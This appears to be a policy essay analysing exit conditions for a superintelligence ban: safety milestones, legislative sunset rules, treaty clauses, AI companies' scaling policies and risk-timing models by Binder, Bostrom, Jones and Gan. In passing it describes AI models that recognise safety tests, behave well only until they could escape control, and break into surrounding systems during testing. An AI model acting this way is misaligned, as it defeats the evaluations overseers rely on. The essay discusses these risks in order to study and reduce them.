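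A milestone based on expert consensus would also have to specify how likely the experts must think it is that the system is safe. If every expert thought a superintelligence was 95% likely to be safe, they would all agree that it was probably safe, but by their own estimate building it would carry a 1 in 20 chance of disaster. If a thousand experts had all read the same test results, their agreement would be only about as reliable as those results, because they would not have checked the system independently.

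### Whether evidence from weaker systems carries over

Yudkowsky and Soares think the evidence from safety tests will fail when it is needed, once an AI is able to overpower humanity. Until then, the AI has good reason to behave well whatever its aims are, since misbehaving would get it retrained. After that, the reason disappears, so tests run beforehand can't show how the AI will behave. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs, except that with AI everyone's life is at stake.

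Most engineering became safe because people learned from failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% a decade. People survived the collapses and learned from them, which nobody could do if the first misaligned superintelligence killed everyone.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, is less pessimistic but shares part of the worry. He told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the companies' plans could work, but that he expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level and the companies have no data from beyond that point. As an example, he described a model that his team at DeepMind had trained around 2022 to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it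 would readily write horribly racist poems. The good behaviour hadn't carried over to a new kind of task, even at the same level of ability.

The best reply is that developers don't have to make the jump all at once. They could raise capability in small steps, predict how each new model would behave, and stop if a prediction failed. Each generation of trusted models could help study and supervise the next, as in Plan A. There is some evidence that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed far better than the weaker model, at about the level of GPT-3.5, though worse than if it had been trained on correct answers.

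Small steps help only if each one is very reliable. If each of twenty steps has a 99% chance of preserving a model's good aims, the chance that those aims survive all twenty is 82%. At 99.9% per step, it is 98%. One step also differs from the rest because it produces the first model that could succeed in escaping human control. Developers could rehearse that step by giving weaker models a seemingly real chance to escape, but these rehearsals become less convincing as models get better at spotting tests.

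Good theory could narrow the gap. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had no safe way to test whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, so they relied on calculations, which correctly showed that it wouldn't. But the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, who understood bombs far better than anyone understands neural networks, expected about 6 megatons in 1954 and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

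Evidence from weaker systems can partly carry over to stronger ones. It can rule out methods that already fail, and successful predictions over many small steps should raise our confidence. At present, it can't support a claim that the risk is anywhere near as low as 1 in 100 million, and it may not even support a claim of 1 in 10.

### How much safety research a ban would permit

A ban can slow alignment research and so delay the milestone that would end it. Suppose alignment would take 20 years at today's pace. A ban with a steady 1% yearly chance of failing has about an 82% chance of lasting that long. If the ban slows the research to a quarter of its pace, it has to last 80 years, and the chance falls to about 45%.

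MIRI's draft treaty would hinder work on some candidate milestones much more than others. Work on proofs needs little training compute, and people could keep studying the internals of existing models. Experiments that plant aims in models or change their beliefs also need little. By the usual rule of thumb, training a trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations, well below the level at which the treaty requires approval. But the compute limits would prevent researchers from raising capability in small steps and checking their predictions on stronger models, which is the most direct way to find out whether evidence from weaker models still holds.

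The treaty's research ban could also block useful safety methods. In 2017, partly out of concern for safety, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. The method later helped to make ChatGPT useful. Under the treaty, officials might well have banned the method because it was a better way to train general-purpose AI.

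A ban would still allow theoretical work, which Irving considers underexplored because AI companies have done so well by tinkering. His new organisation, Resolution, combines mathematical models with scaled-down experiments meant to reproduce problems that appear when AI exceeds human level. He doesn't expect a complete proof of safety. Showing that a method fails would also be useful, since governments could then rule it out.

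Governments that wanted more direct evidence could let one closely supervised project train a slightly stronger model and study it for several years before deciding on the next step. They could require the project to use safer methods even if these took several times as much computation; Irving suggests that a pause would make methods 2 to 10 times slower practical. The project would itself be dangerous, because its staff would have the knowledge and the chips to go further than the rules allowed. But if governments permitted no stronger models at all, nobody would have practised moving to a stronger model before they lifted the ban.

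## Who decides when a ban ends

Somebody has to apply a safety test and act on the result. They can mistakenly lift a ban while superintelligence is still dangerous, or keep it after researchers have made superintelligence safe. The rules for ending a ban affect how likely each mistake is, even if the test stays the same.

### Who can block a decision

In the United States, a new law normally needs a majority in the House of Representatives, 60 of the 100 senators (because 41 can block a vote) and the president's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The House, the Senate and the president can each stop a bill, so how long a ban lasts depends heavily on whether its supporters have to pass a bill to extend it or its opponents have to pass one to repeal it.

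| What the law provides | Who can end the ban alone | Who can keep it alone |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses unless Congress renews it | A House majority, 41 senators or, usually, the president | Nobody |
| It continues until Congress repeals it | Nobody | A House majority, 41 senators or, usually, the president |
| It ends when a review body finds superintelligence safe | The review body | Nobody, but the review body and anyone able to block repeal can do so together |

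A ban with an expiry date can lapse even when the president and most senators say they support renewing it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another bill, and President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal. The Senate then rejected the whole bill, and the ban expired that September.

The risk of losing a renewal vote also adds up. If a superintelligence ban came up for renewal every five years and had a 95% chance of being renewed each time, it would have only about a 60% chance of lasting through ten votes.

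Legal scholars disagree about whether expiry dates improve laws. Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), notes that a significant share of the laws Congress handles end automatically unless it reauthorises them. He favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, since legislators know little at first and can correct their mistakes later. Kysar (2011) replies that expiry dates don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Neither view supports an expiry date for a ban on dangerous AI, because letting the ban lapse by mistake might be impossible to correct.

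Research on American states supports the same conclusion. Jones and Quandt, in *The economic effects of sunset laws*, find that expiry dates work best when legislators might actually let a law or agency expire. A Mercatus Center study, *Sunset Legislation in the States*, adds that the threat of expiry gives legislators influence over an agency's agenda. That influence may be useful over a board that licenses hairdressers, but a regulator guarding against superintelligence would have to please legislators whom AI companies were lobbying in order to stay in existence.

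A duty to review a ban changes little if the reviewers can only give advice, because the ban continues until somebody lifts it, as the whaling moratorium has. MIRI's draft treaty, which calls for conferences every three years, would work the same way. If the reviewers' finding ends the ban automatically, companies that want it to end know they have to persuade the reviewers.

Congress could make an overlong ban less likely without letting it lapse. It has sometimes promised presidents a quick yes-or-no vote on trade deals, with no amendments and no filibuster. It could promise the same kind of vote once a safety body had approved a superintelligence. The safety body could not end the ban alone, but its approval would allow a simple majority in each chamber to do so.

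### Expiry and escape in treaties

Governments also put end dates in treaties to protect themselves against bad luck. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that they choose a limited duration more often when they are less certain how an agreement will turn out. If a trade deal ends up favouring one side, the other can wait for it to expire and bargain again. This protection depends on both countries still being there to bargain, which people who fear superintelligence would not take for granted.

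An escape clause lets a country break a rule temporarily without leaving the treaty. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* presents a model in which such clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting, provided that using them has a cost fixed in advance. If the cost is too low, countries use the clause all the time, and if it is too high, they may as well quit. *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes the risk that, without any flexibility, negotiators will weaken the rules until the most reluctant government accepts them.

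A superintelligence treaty couldn't allow a temporary exception to its main prohibition, but it could allow exceptions to its compute limits. A country that wanted a larger medical model, for example, might pay for extra inspectors and train it in a data centre that a rival could switch off. Such exceptions would let governments relieve pressure on the treaty without ending the ban.

### The trade rule for provisional bans

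The World Trade Organization (WTO) has probably the nearest thing to a general legal rule for ending a precautionary ban. Its SPS Agreement covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as pests and contaminated food. Countries must normally base these measures on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient, and it works in four steps:

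1. A government may act provisionally only if there isn't enough scientific evidence to assess the risk.
2. It must base the measure on whatever relevant information exists.
3. It must seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment.
4. It must review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

In 1999 the WTO's appeals body applied this rule to Japan, which required exporters to prove separately for each variety of fruit that their pest treatments worked. It held that a reasonable period depends partly on how hard the missing information is to get. The information Japan needed was fairly easy to get, and Japan lost. By that reasoning, a superintelligence ban could last for decades if alignment were hard enough to study.

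The third step is the most useful to copy. A government that banned superintelligence because it didn't know enough would also have to pay for the research that might end the ban. MIRI's draft treaty permits some safety research, but a duty to seek the missing evidence would be stronger, because officials who refused every experiment would then be breaking the treaty.

But Article 5.7 doesn't force a government to lift a measure. If a country fails to review its measure, the measure stays in force until another country brings a complaint and wins. Better evidence may also justify a permanent ban, since WTO members can choose how much risk they will accept. The European Union has banned beef from hormone-treated cattle since the 1980s. In 2003 it reclassified its ban on five of the hormones as provisional, and that ban was still in force more than twenty years later.

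The rule also needs a working court. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which by December 2019 could no longer hear new cases. Since then, a government that loses at the first stage has been able to appeal to a body that can't rule. Anyone who wanted to prolong a superintelligence ban, or to escape one, could try to disable the body that rules on it in the same way.

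### How wrong approvals add up

Suppose reviewers meet every three years for sixty years, during which nobody manages to make superintelligence safe. At each review they have a 5% chance of wrongly declaring it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong release is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This is equivalent to a hazard of about 1.7% a year, higher than the 1% assumed earlier for the steady ban. Strictly speaking, the ban hasn't failed in such a case, because the developer had permission, so even a perfectly enforced ban could end in disaster.

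A stricter test would prevent some wrong approvals but would also reject more systems that really were safe. If reviewers meet every d years and wrongly reject a safe system with probability b, the average wait after researchers find a real solution is

d/2 + d × b / (1 − b)

The first part is the wait for the next review, and the second is the delay caused by wrong rejections. The following invented figures show how the two mistakes trade off.

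| Design | Chance of a wrong release in 60 years | Average wait after a real solution |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years, 5% wrong approvals, 20% wrong rejections | 64% | 2.3 years |
| Stricter test: 1% and 50% | 18% | 4.5 years |
| Extremely strict test: 0.1% and 90% | 2% | 28.5 years |
| First test, but every 10 years | 26% | 7.5 years |
| First test, but two independent panels must both approve | 5% | 3.2 years |
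| First test, then two three-year trial stages | 9% | 8.3 years |

A long wait is dangerous too. If there is a 1% chance each year that other people break the ban, the extremely strict test adds a more than 20% chance that they break it while a safe method goes unused.

Using two panels looks like the best option only because the table assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If half of each panel's wrong approvals come from something that fools both, such as a model that recognises safety tests, the chance of a wrong release rises from 5% to about 40%. The two panels would therefore need to use different kinds of evidence, and preferably have different funders.

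In the last row, developers first run the approved system in two restricted trials, each with an assumed 70% chance of exposing a dangerous system. Only 9% of wrong approvals would get through both (0.3 × 0.3). Such trials work only for stages that people can reverse. Officials could withdraw permission for a somewhat stronger model in a sealed data centre, but perhaps not for the first model able to escape from one. By then, companies might also have built businesses on the earlier stages and would fight to keep them.

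Errors at successive reviews may not be independent. If the 5% is the chance that the test has a permanent flaw, repeating the test twenty times leaves the total risk at 5%. But developers learn from rejection and may get better at satisfying reviewers without making their systems safer. Under the stricter test, if the wrong-approval rate started at 1% and rose by a tenth of its previous value at each review, the sixty-year risk would be over 40% instead of 18%.

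The 64% figure also assumes that researchers never succeed. If they have a 2% chance each year of finding a real solution, the first approval would still be wrong about 44% of the time under the original test and about 14% of the time under the stricter one. When real solutions are rare, even a fairly accurate panel will approve many false ones. Governments could give the panel fewer chances to err by holding a full review only when a developer has new evidence of a kind specified in advance.

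### Companies as their own judges

AI companies' safety policies already set conditions for stopping and restarting work, and each company judges for itself whether it has met them. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability and the company didn't have the required safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay in two situations involving AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

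- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

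Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation that worries most people. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't committed to it. It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its danger thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

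Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, though the trust can ask for it. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February.

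Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about what it will do than to make a promise it wouldn't keep. They point out that the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors didn't match Anthropic's safeguards, and that it gave the company a reason not to admit a model had reached a threshold. They still expect the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, and complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, so it was never as binding as people thought.

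OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development when a model reaches the "Critical" level, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

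On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, but let other work continue. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The pause was also a response to the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra.

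OpenAI restarted a large paused run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

The company had some evidence for that judgment. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59%. But a model might also produce these results because it recognised the tests. OpenAI had also chosen the safeguards, tested them and approved the result itself.

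OpenAI was also deciding what the Critical standard required while trying to meet it. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still under way.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the slowdown a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. In the same week, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but nobody outside them had the authority to decide. A government that let developers judge when a superintelligence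 ban should end would have the same problem, with far more at stake.

### A moratorium that ends with a law

Bernie Sanders proposed a very different exit in March 2026. His S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe and effective
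- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of nearby communities

One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. A court could then easily check whether the moratorium had ended, and no company could claim to have met the conditions on its own.

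But this is a political milestone, and Congress could reach it before researchers had solved alignment, as with the pause in Sanders's later bill. Congress could also leave the moratorium in place long after they had solved it if senators disagreed about union jobs.

The bill may be better suited to its actual subject, data centres, which affect wages and electricity bills as well as safety. Legislators are the right people to weigh these effects against each other, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a model is hiding its aims. The quick procedure described above would therefore start with a safety body.

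### Whether anyone can measure public consent

S. 4214 also quotes the Statement on Superintelligence's requirement for "strong public buy-in", but neither document defines the phrase. Someone would have to decide what to ask the public, whom to ask and how much support counts as strong.

A simple polling threshold would be easy to pass by luck. Suppose the condition is 60% support and true support is 58%. A poll of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of showing at least 60%. With one poll a month, the chance of at least one such result within a year is about 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). Averaging a year of polls would mostly solve this.

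Choosing what to ask people is harder. They might support a superintelligence that scientists had shown to be safe, but oppose one that a particular company wanted to switch on next month. Many would change their minds as they learned more, or as companies spent money to persuade them. Developers could campaign for consent through their own products.

A citizens' assembly can give people time to learn about a subject before they give an opinion. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence on abortion over several weekends, and 64% recommended allowing it without restriction as to reasons. The following year, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. This suggests that assemblies can predict informed opinion on an unfamiliar subject better than a quick poll can, though one case doesn't prove it.

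Sweden has kept local consent separate from safety assessment in its plans to bury nuclear waste. The radiation regulator assesses the danger, while the municipality that would host the site can normally veto it. The regulator recommended approval in 2018, the council of Östhammar voted 38 to 11 in favour in 2020, and the government gave permission in 2022. The councillors could decide whether their town was willing to host the site without having to judge how fast the copper canisters would corrode.

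Superintelligence could affect everyone, so no single community's consent would be enough. A worldwide referendum is unrealistic, and some governments that would have to join a treaty don't hold free elections. In a treaty led by the United States and China, "public buy-in" might in practice mean the consent of two governments. That would be easy to measure, but it is much less than the signatories who called for public buy-in asked for.

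Legislators in a democracy could at least make it hard to manufacture public consent quickly. Sweden normally requires two parliamentary votes, with a general election between them, to change its constitution. If a country applied the same rule to lifting a superintelligence ban, voters could remove the politicians who supported lifting it before the second vote.

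## When waiting stops being worth its cost

The safety limits and voting rules described so far need somebody to pick a number, such as a 1 in 100 million chance of disaster or 60% public support. A few researchers have instead tried to calculate when a ban should end, by weighing the danger of waiting another year against the safety that another year of research would add.

### State risk and step risk

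In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk lasts as long as people stay in a dangerous situation, such as a world full of nuclear weapons, so it adds up over time. A step risk comes from making a transition, and going slowly doesn't add to it.

Under a superintelligence ban, the state risk includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and somebody breaking the ban. The step risk is the chance of disaster when people launch a superintelligence with permission. Research can reduce the step risk, but the state risk keeps adding up while the researchers work.

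### Binder's exit rule

Damon Binder published a very simple model of this trade-off in 2021. Let m be the yearly hazard of waiting and P the chance that a launch would kill everyone. P starts at P₀ and falls at a steady proportional rate k, so after t years it is P₀ × e^(−kt). The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

Waiting slightly longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of kP a year. It also costs m × (1 − P) a year, because a disaster during the wait matters only if the launch would have gone well. The best moment to launch is when these are equal:

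kP = m(1 − P), which gives P = m / (m + k)

The time needed to get there is ln(P₀ / P) / k. Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 5% a year:

| | Waiting costs 0.1% a year | Waiting costs 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to launch | After 46 years | After less than 4 years |
| Launch risk at that time | 2% | 17% |
| Chance of surviving both | 94% | 80% |

The 0.1% column could describe an almost unbreakable ban in a world with some other dangers. The 1% column fits the steady ban from earlier, if any failure would kill everyone. Under that ban, waiting 46 years would give people a 62% chance of surviving, compared with 80% if they launched at once.

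So when a ban doesn't hold well, it makes sense to end it earlier and accept a higher launch risk. To choose a sensible safety standard, a government must also estimate how well its ban will hold. With research at the same pace, waiting for the launch risk to fall to 1 in a million would make sense only if waiting carried a risk of less than about 1 in 20 million a year.

### If a broken ban isn't always fatal

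Counting every failure of the ban as total loss is harsh, since a superintelligence built illegally might turn out to be safe. Say it would kill everyone with probability q and otherwise turn out well. If there are no other dangers, the rule becomes

P = q × m / (m + k)

With a 1% yearly chance of failure and q at 50%, the best launch risk falls from 17% to 8%, and the best wait rises from under 4 years to about 17. If violators were always exactly as safe as an authorised project, the leak would be no reason to hurry. They would probably be less safe, because they would work in secret with few outside checks. They might also use a superintelligence they could control to rule everyone else, which many people would count as a failure too.

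Binder's model also oddly implies that if research stopped making progress, launching immediately would be best, even at a 95% risk. Any constant danger eventually kills everyone, so in the long run even a 5% chance of success is better than waiting. But the lives people lead in the meantime have no value in the model. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and supporters of a permanent ban would value those years a great deal.

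### Counting only people now alive

In February 2026, Bostrom did a similar calculation from a "person-affecting" standpoint, counting only people now alive. On this view, ordinary deaths count much more heavily against waiting. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, a death rate of 2.5% a year. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average.

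If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a risk x of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on superintelligence nearly abolishing death from ageing.

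When people can also choose the date, Bostrom's best launch risk is

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is today's death rate and m₁ is the rate after success, about 0.07% a year. This is Binder's rule with a small correction for the value of the years people live before the launch. With k at 5%, they should launch once the risk is below 32%, so a superintelligence with a 20% chance of killing everyone would already be safe enough.

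Bostrom gives the best delays for many combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
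| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

The published table has 14.3 years in place of the 31, but a commenter noticed that the formula gives 31.4.

Slow progress favours an early launch because waiting gains little, and very fast progress favours one because researchers soon finish. The best delay is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow, but it also depends on how people value the future. With an 80% starting risk and 1% progress, the best delay rises from 14 years to 76 if people discount future years at 3% a year. It falls to 27 years if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good.

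Better medicine would make waiting less deadly. If researchers were about to cut age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would expose people to about the same risk of death as a delay of under ten years does now. A ban that covered only superintelligence would let researchers use less powerful AI to look for such treatments. Readers complained that Bostrom treats such medical progress as a side case and never estimates how likely it is.

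### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom's advice to move fast and then pause briefly comes from a model in which safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists. In one version, the launch risk falls by 5% a year during the five years before the system exists. Afterwards it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, then slows again. If the starting risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If developers could also shorten the initial five-year stage, they should skip that stage and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise.

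He chose those rates to illustrate a plausible pattern, not from measurements, and another plausible model supports the opposite order. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) considers the 18 months in which AI might go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. In its model, the chance of catastrophe in that period is 75% if development continues at full speed. If developers paused for a year at the very start and moved their research computers to safety work, the chance would fall to 15%.

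In Gan's calculations, pausing later does better than pausing at once if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of what researchers learned early on stops being useful. These assumptions were chosen to favour waiting, but the gain is still small. The best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

Bostrom's and Gan's models disagree mainly because Bostrom's puts all the AI danger at the launch, while Gan's also includes the danger of building and running earlier AI systems. The break-ins by AI agents during testing in 2026 suggest that Gan is right to include it. But Gan's figures also start from somebody's judgement about the danger, so we can't use them to work out how large that part of the risk is.

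### Why the same philosopher once favoured long delays

Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live. If civilisation could last for billions of years, a one-year delay would lose less than a billionth of the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1% of it, or 10 million years out of a billion. Matthew Barnett rejected this older calculation in his argument against an indefinite pause. Another critical essay, *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, calls *Astronomical Waste* the intellectual foundation for treating AI differently from ordinary policy questions.

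Nobody could wait 10 million years. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting even 10,000 years. One percentage point of extra safety would then be worth a wait of roughly ten years, or one year if the hazard were 1%. The 10-million-year figure applies only if waiting is almost perfectly safe. Otherwise, someone who cares about all future generations should use something like Binder's rule.

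The 2003 essay already accepted that speed matters more if only existing people count. The two papers therefore reach different conclusions mostly because they count different people, and someone could accept the arithmetic in both.

### Jones's growth models

The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. His 2016 paper *Life and Growth* argues that safety can become a luxury, because richer people gain less from extra spending and so may prefer slower growth and longer lives.

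His 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* applies similar reasoning to AI. In one example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people can switch it off whenever they like and keep the wealth. They should switch it off when a year of life is worth

10% / 1% = 10 years of consumption

Jones puts the current value at about six. If every doubling of income benefits people equally, that value takes 40 years to reach ten, and people should accept a 33% chance of extinction during that time. If the benefit of extra income falls faster, following a formula economists often use, they should stop after four or five years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. The two cases differ only in the assumption about how much people benefit from being richer.

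Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model should accept far more risk if AI also reduces death rates. Extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer, but extra years of life lose value much more slowly.

*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to let people pause AI and work on safety. An August 2025 update reported a mistake in the code used to find the best pause. The code could settle on an option that beat similar ones and miss a better option that was less similar. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in the model in some cases.

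Jones's example suits AI that people can turn off. If a superintelligence had escaped control, people could not choose to stop after four years.

### Consent and the surgery comparison

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, strongly criticised Bostrom's 2026 paper for counting only existing people, and for measuring the length and quality of their lives while mostly ignoring what else they want. Many people care about their descendants or humanity's survival. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for the prospect of living to 1,000.

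Häggström criticizes the paper most for not discussing consent. He thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though not necessarily everyone. The surgery comparison makes this omission easy to miss, because a patient accepts the risk of an operation for themselves, while whoever launches a superintelligence accepts a risk for billions of other people.

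Those people would not all make the same choice, either. Bostrom points out that someone old or seriously ill should prefer an earlier launch date than someone young and healthy would. He thinks the best date is also earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off. But a government that launched early for the sake of the sick would also risk the lives of their grandchildren.

Häggström also suspects that Bostrom, when challenged, will disown the recommendations by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom did tell other critics that he considers the person-affecting view only part of a more complicated truth, and he writes in the conclusion that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But the paper's opening claim that superintelligence is like risky surgery has no such qualification, and a politician could easily repeat it without the assumptions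 behind it.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper tested how much the best launch date changes if people care slightly about future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people who consider only their own lives should launch in about eight months, and would live another 1,120 years on average. If they would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity safer, they could wait 11 years. The launch risk would fall from about 19% to 6%, and they would still expect another 1,008 years. This seems to me the most useful criticism of the paper, because it accepts nearly all of Bostrom's assumptions and still gets a very different date.

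### The unmeasured rate of safety progress

All these timing models depend on how quickly research makes a launch safer, which nobody has measured. Gan derives a figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a good safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a one-year pause and works out how productive the research would have to be to achieve that cut. In Binder's formula, the result would be a k of about 100% a year, twenty times the 5% in the earlier example. At that rate, the risk falls by nearly two-thirds each year.

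The following figures for Binder's rule all start from a 20% launch risk.

| Rate of safety progress (k) | Waiting costs 0.1% a year | Waiting costs 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Wait 79 years, launch at 9% risk | Launch now at 20% |
| 5% | 46 years, 2% | 4 years, 17% |
| 20% | 18 years, 0.5% | 7 years, 5% |
| 100% | 5 years, 0.1% | 3 years, 1% |

If the ban itself slowed safety research from 5% a year to 1%, the best wait under a strong ban would grow from 46 years to 79. Even after that longer wait, people would face more than four times the risk they would have faced after 46 years without the slowdown. Under the leaky ban, the same slowdown would leave no point in waiting.

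*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also derives its rate from a guess about what a year's pause would achieve. Changing that guess within a plausible range moves the chance of catastrophe under one policy from 43% to 58%. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the rate determines what a regulator can promise. If safety research might be less than 57% as productive as Gan's estimate, no policy can guarantee both that each of three companies stays below a monthly risk of about 1.6% and that the delay lasts no more than a year.

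People also disagree widely about the starting risk. Gan lists estimates ranging from medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers to the AI Futures Project's 75%. They cover different events and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable. Under Binder's rule, the starting risk affects only how long people wait, because the acceptable launch risk depends on m and k alone. With k at 5% and a strong ban, someone who starts from 5% would wait 19 years and someone who starts from 75% would wait 73. Under the leaky ban, the first would launch today and the second would wait 30 years.

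Two people can therefore agree on an exit condition but disagree about whether the world has already met it. To agree on the condition, they need similar views about how well the ban will hold, how fast safety research will go and whose lives count.

### The value of keeping the choice open

Because a launch may be irreversible, waiting also keeps the choice open, a benefit economists call option value. According to Tan's *The Suicide Region*, the standard theory predicts that investors will wait when they are very uncertain. The United States and China are accelerating AI investment anyway, which Tan attributes to the race between them. Waiting doesn't keep the choice open if a rival may launch first. A ban that both countries trusted would give each of them a reason to wait.

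Suppose a new system is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 2% launch risk, or badly flawed, with a 38% risk. Launching it now carries an average risk of 20%. Ten years of study would show which kind it is. If it is flawed, researchers would need another 20 years to produce a design with a 5% risk. If each year of waiting adds a 0.1% risk, doing the study first raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 95%. If each year adds a 1% risk, the chance of survival is just under 80%, slightly worse than launching at once.

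Bostrom includes something similar in a model where researchers keep testing a system and launch it when the results are good enough. He assumes weak tests: a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass each one 80% of the time. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the launch risk from 20% to 17%. In another, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because researchers can launch sooner if the results are good.

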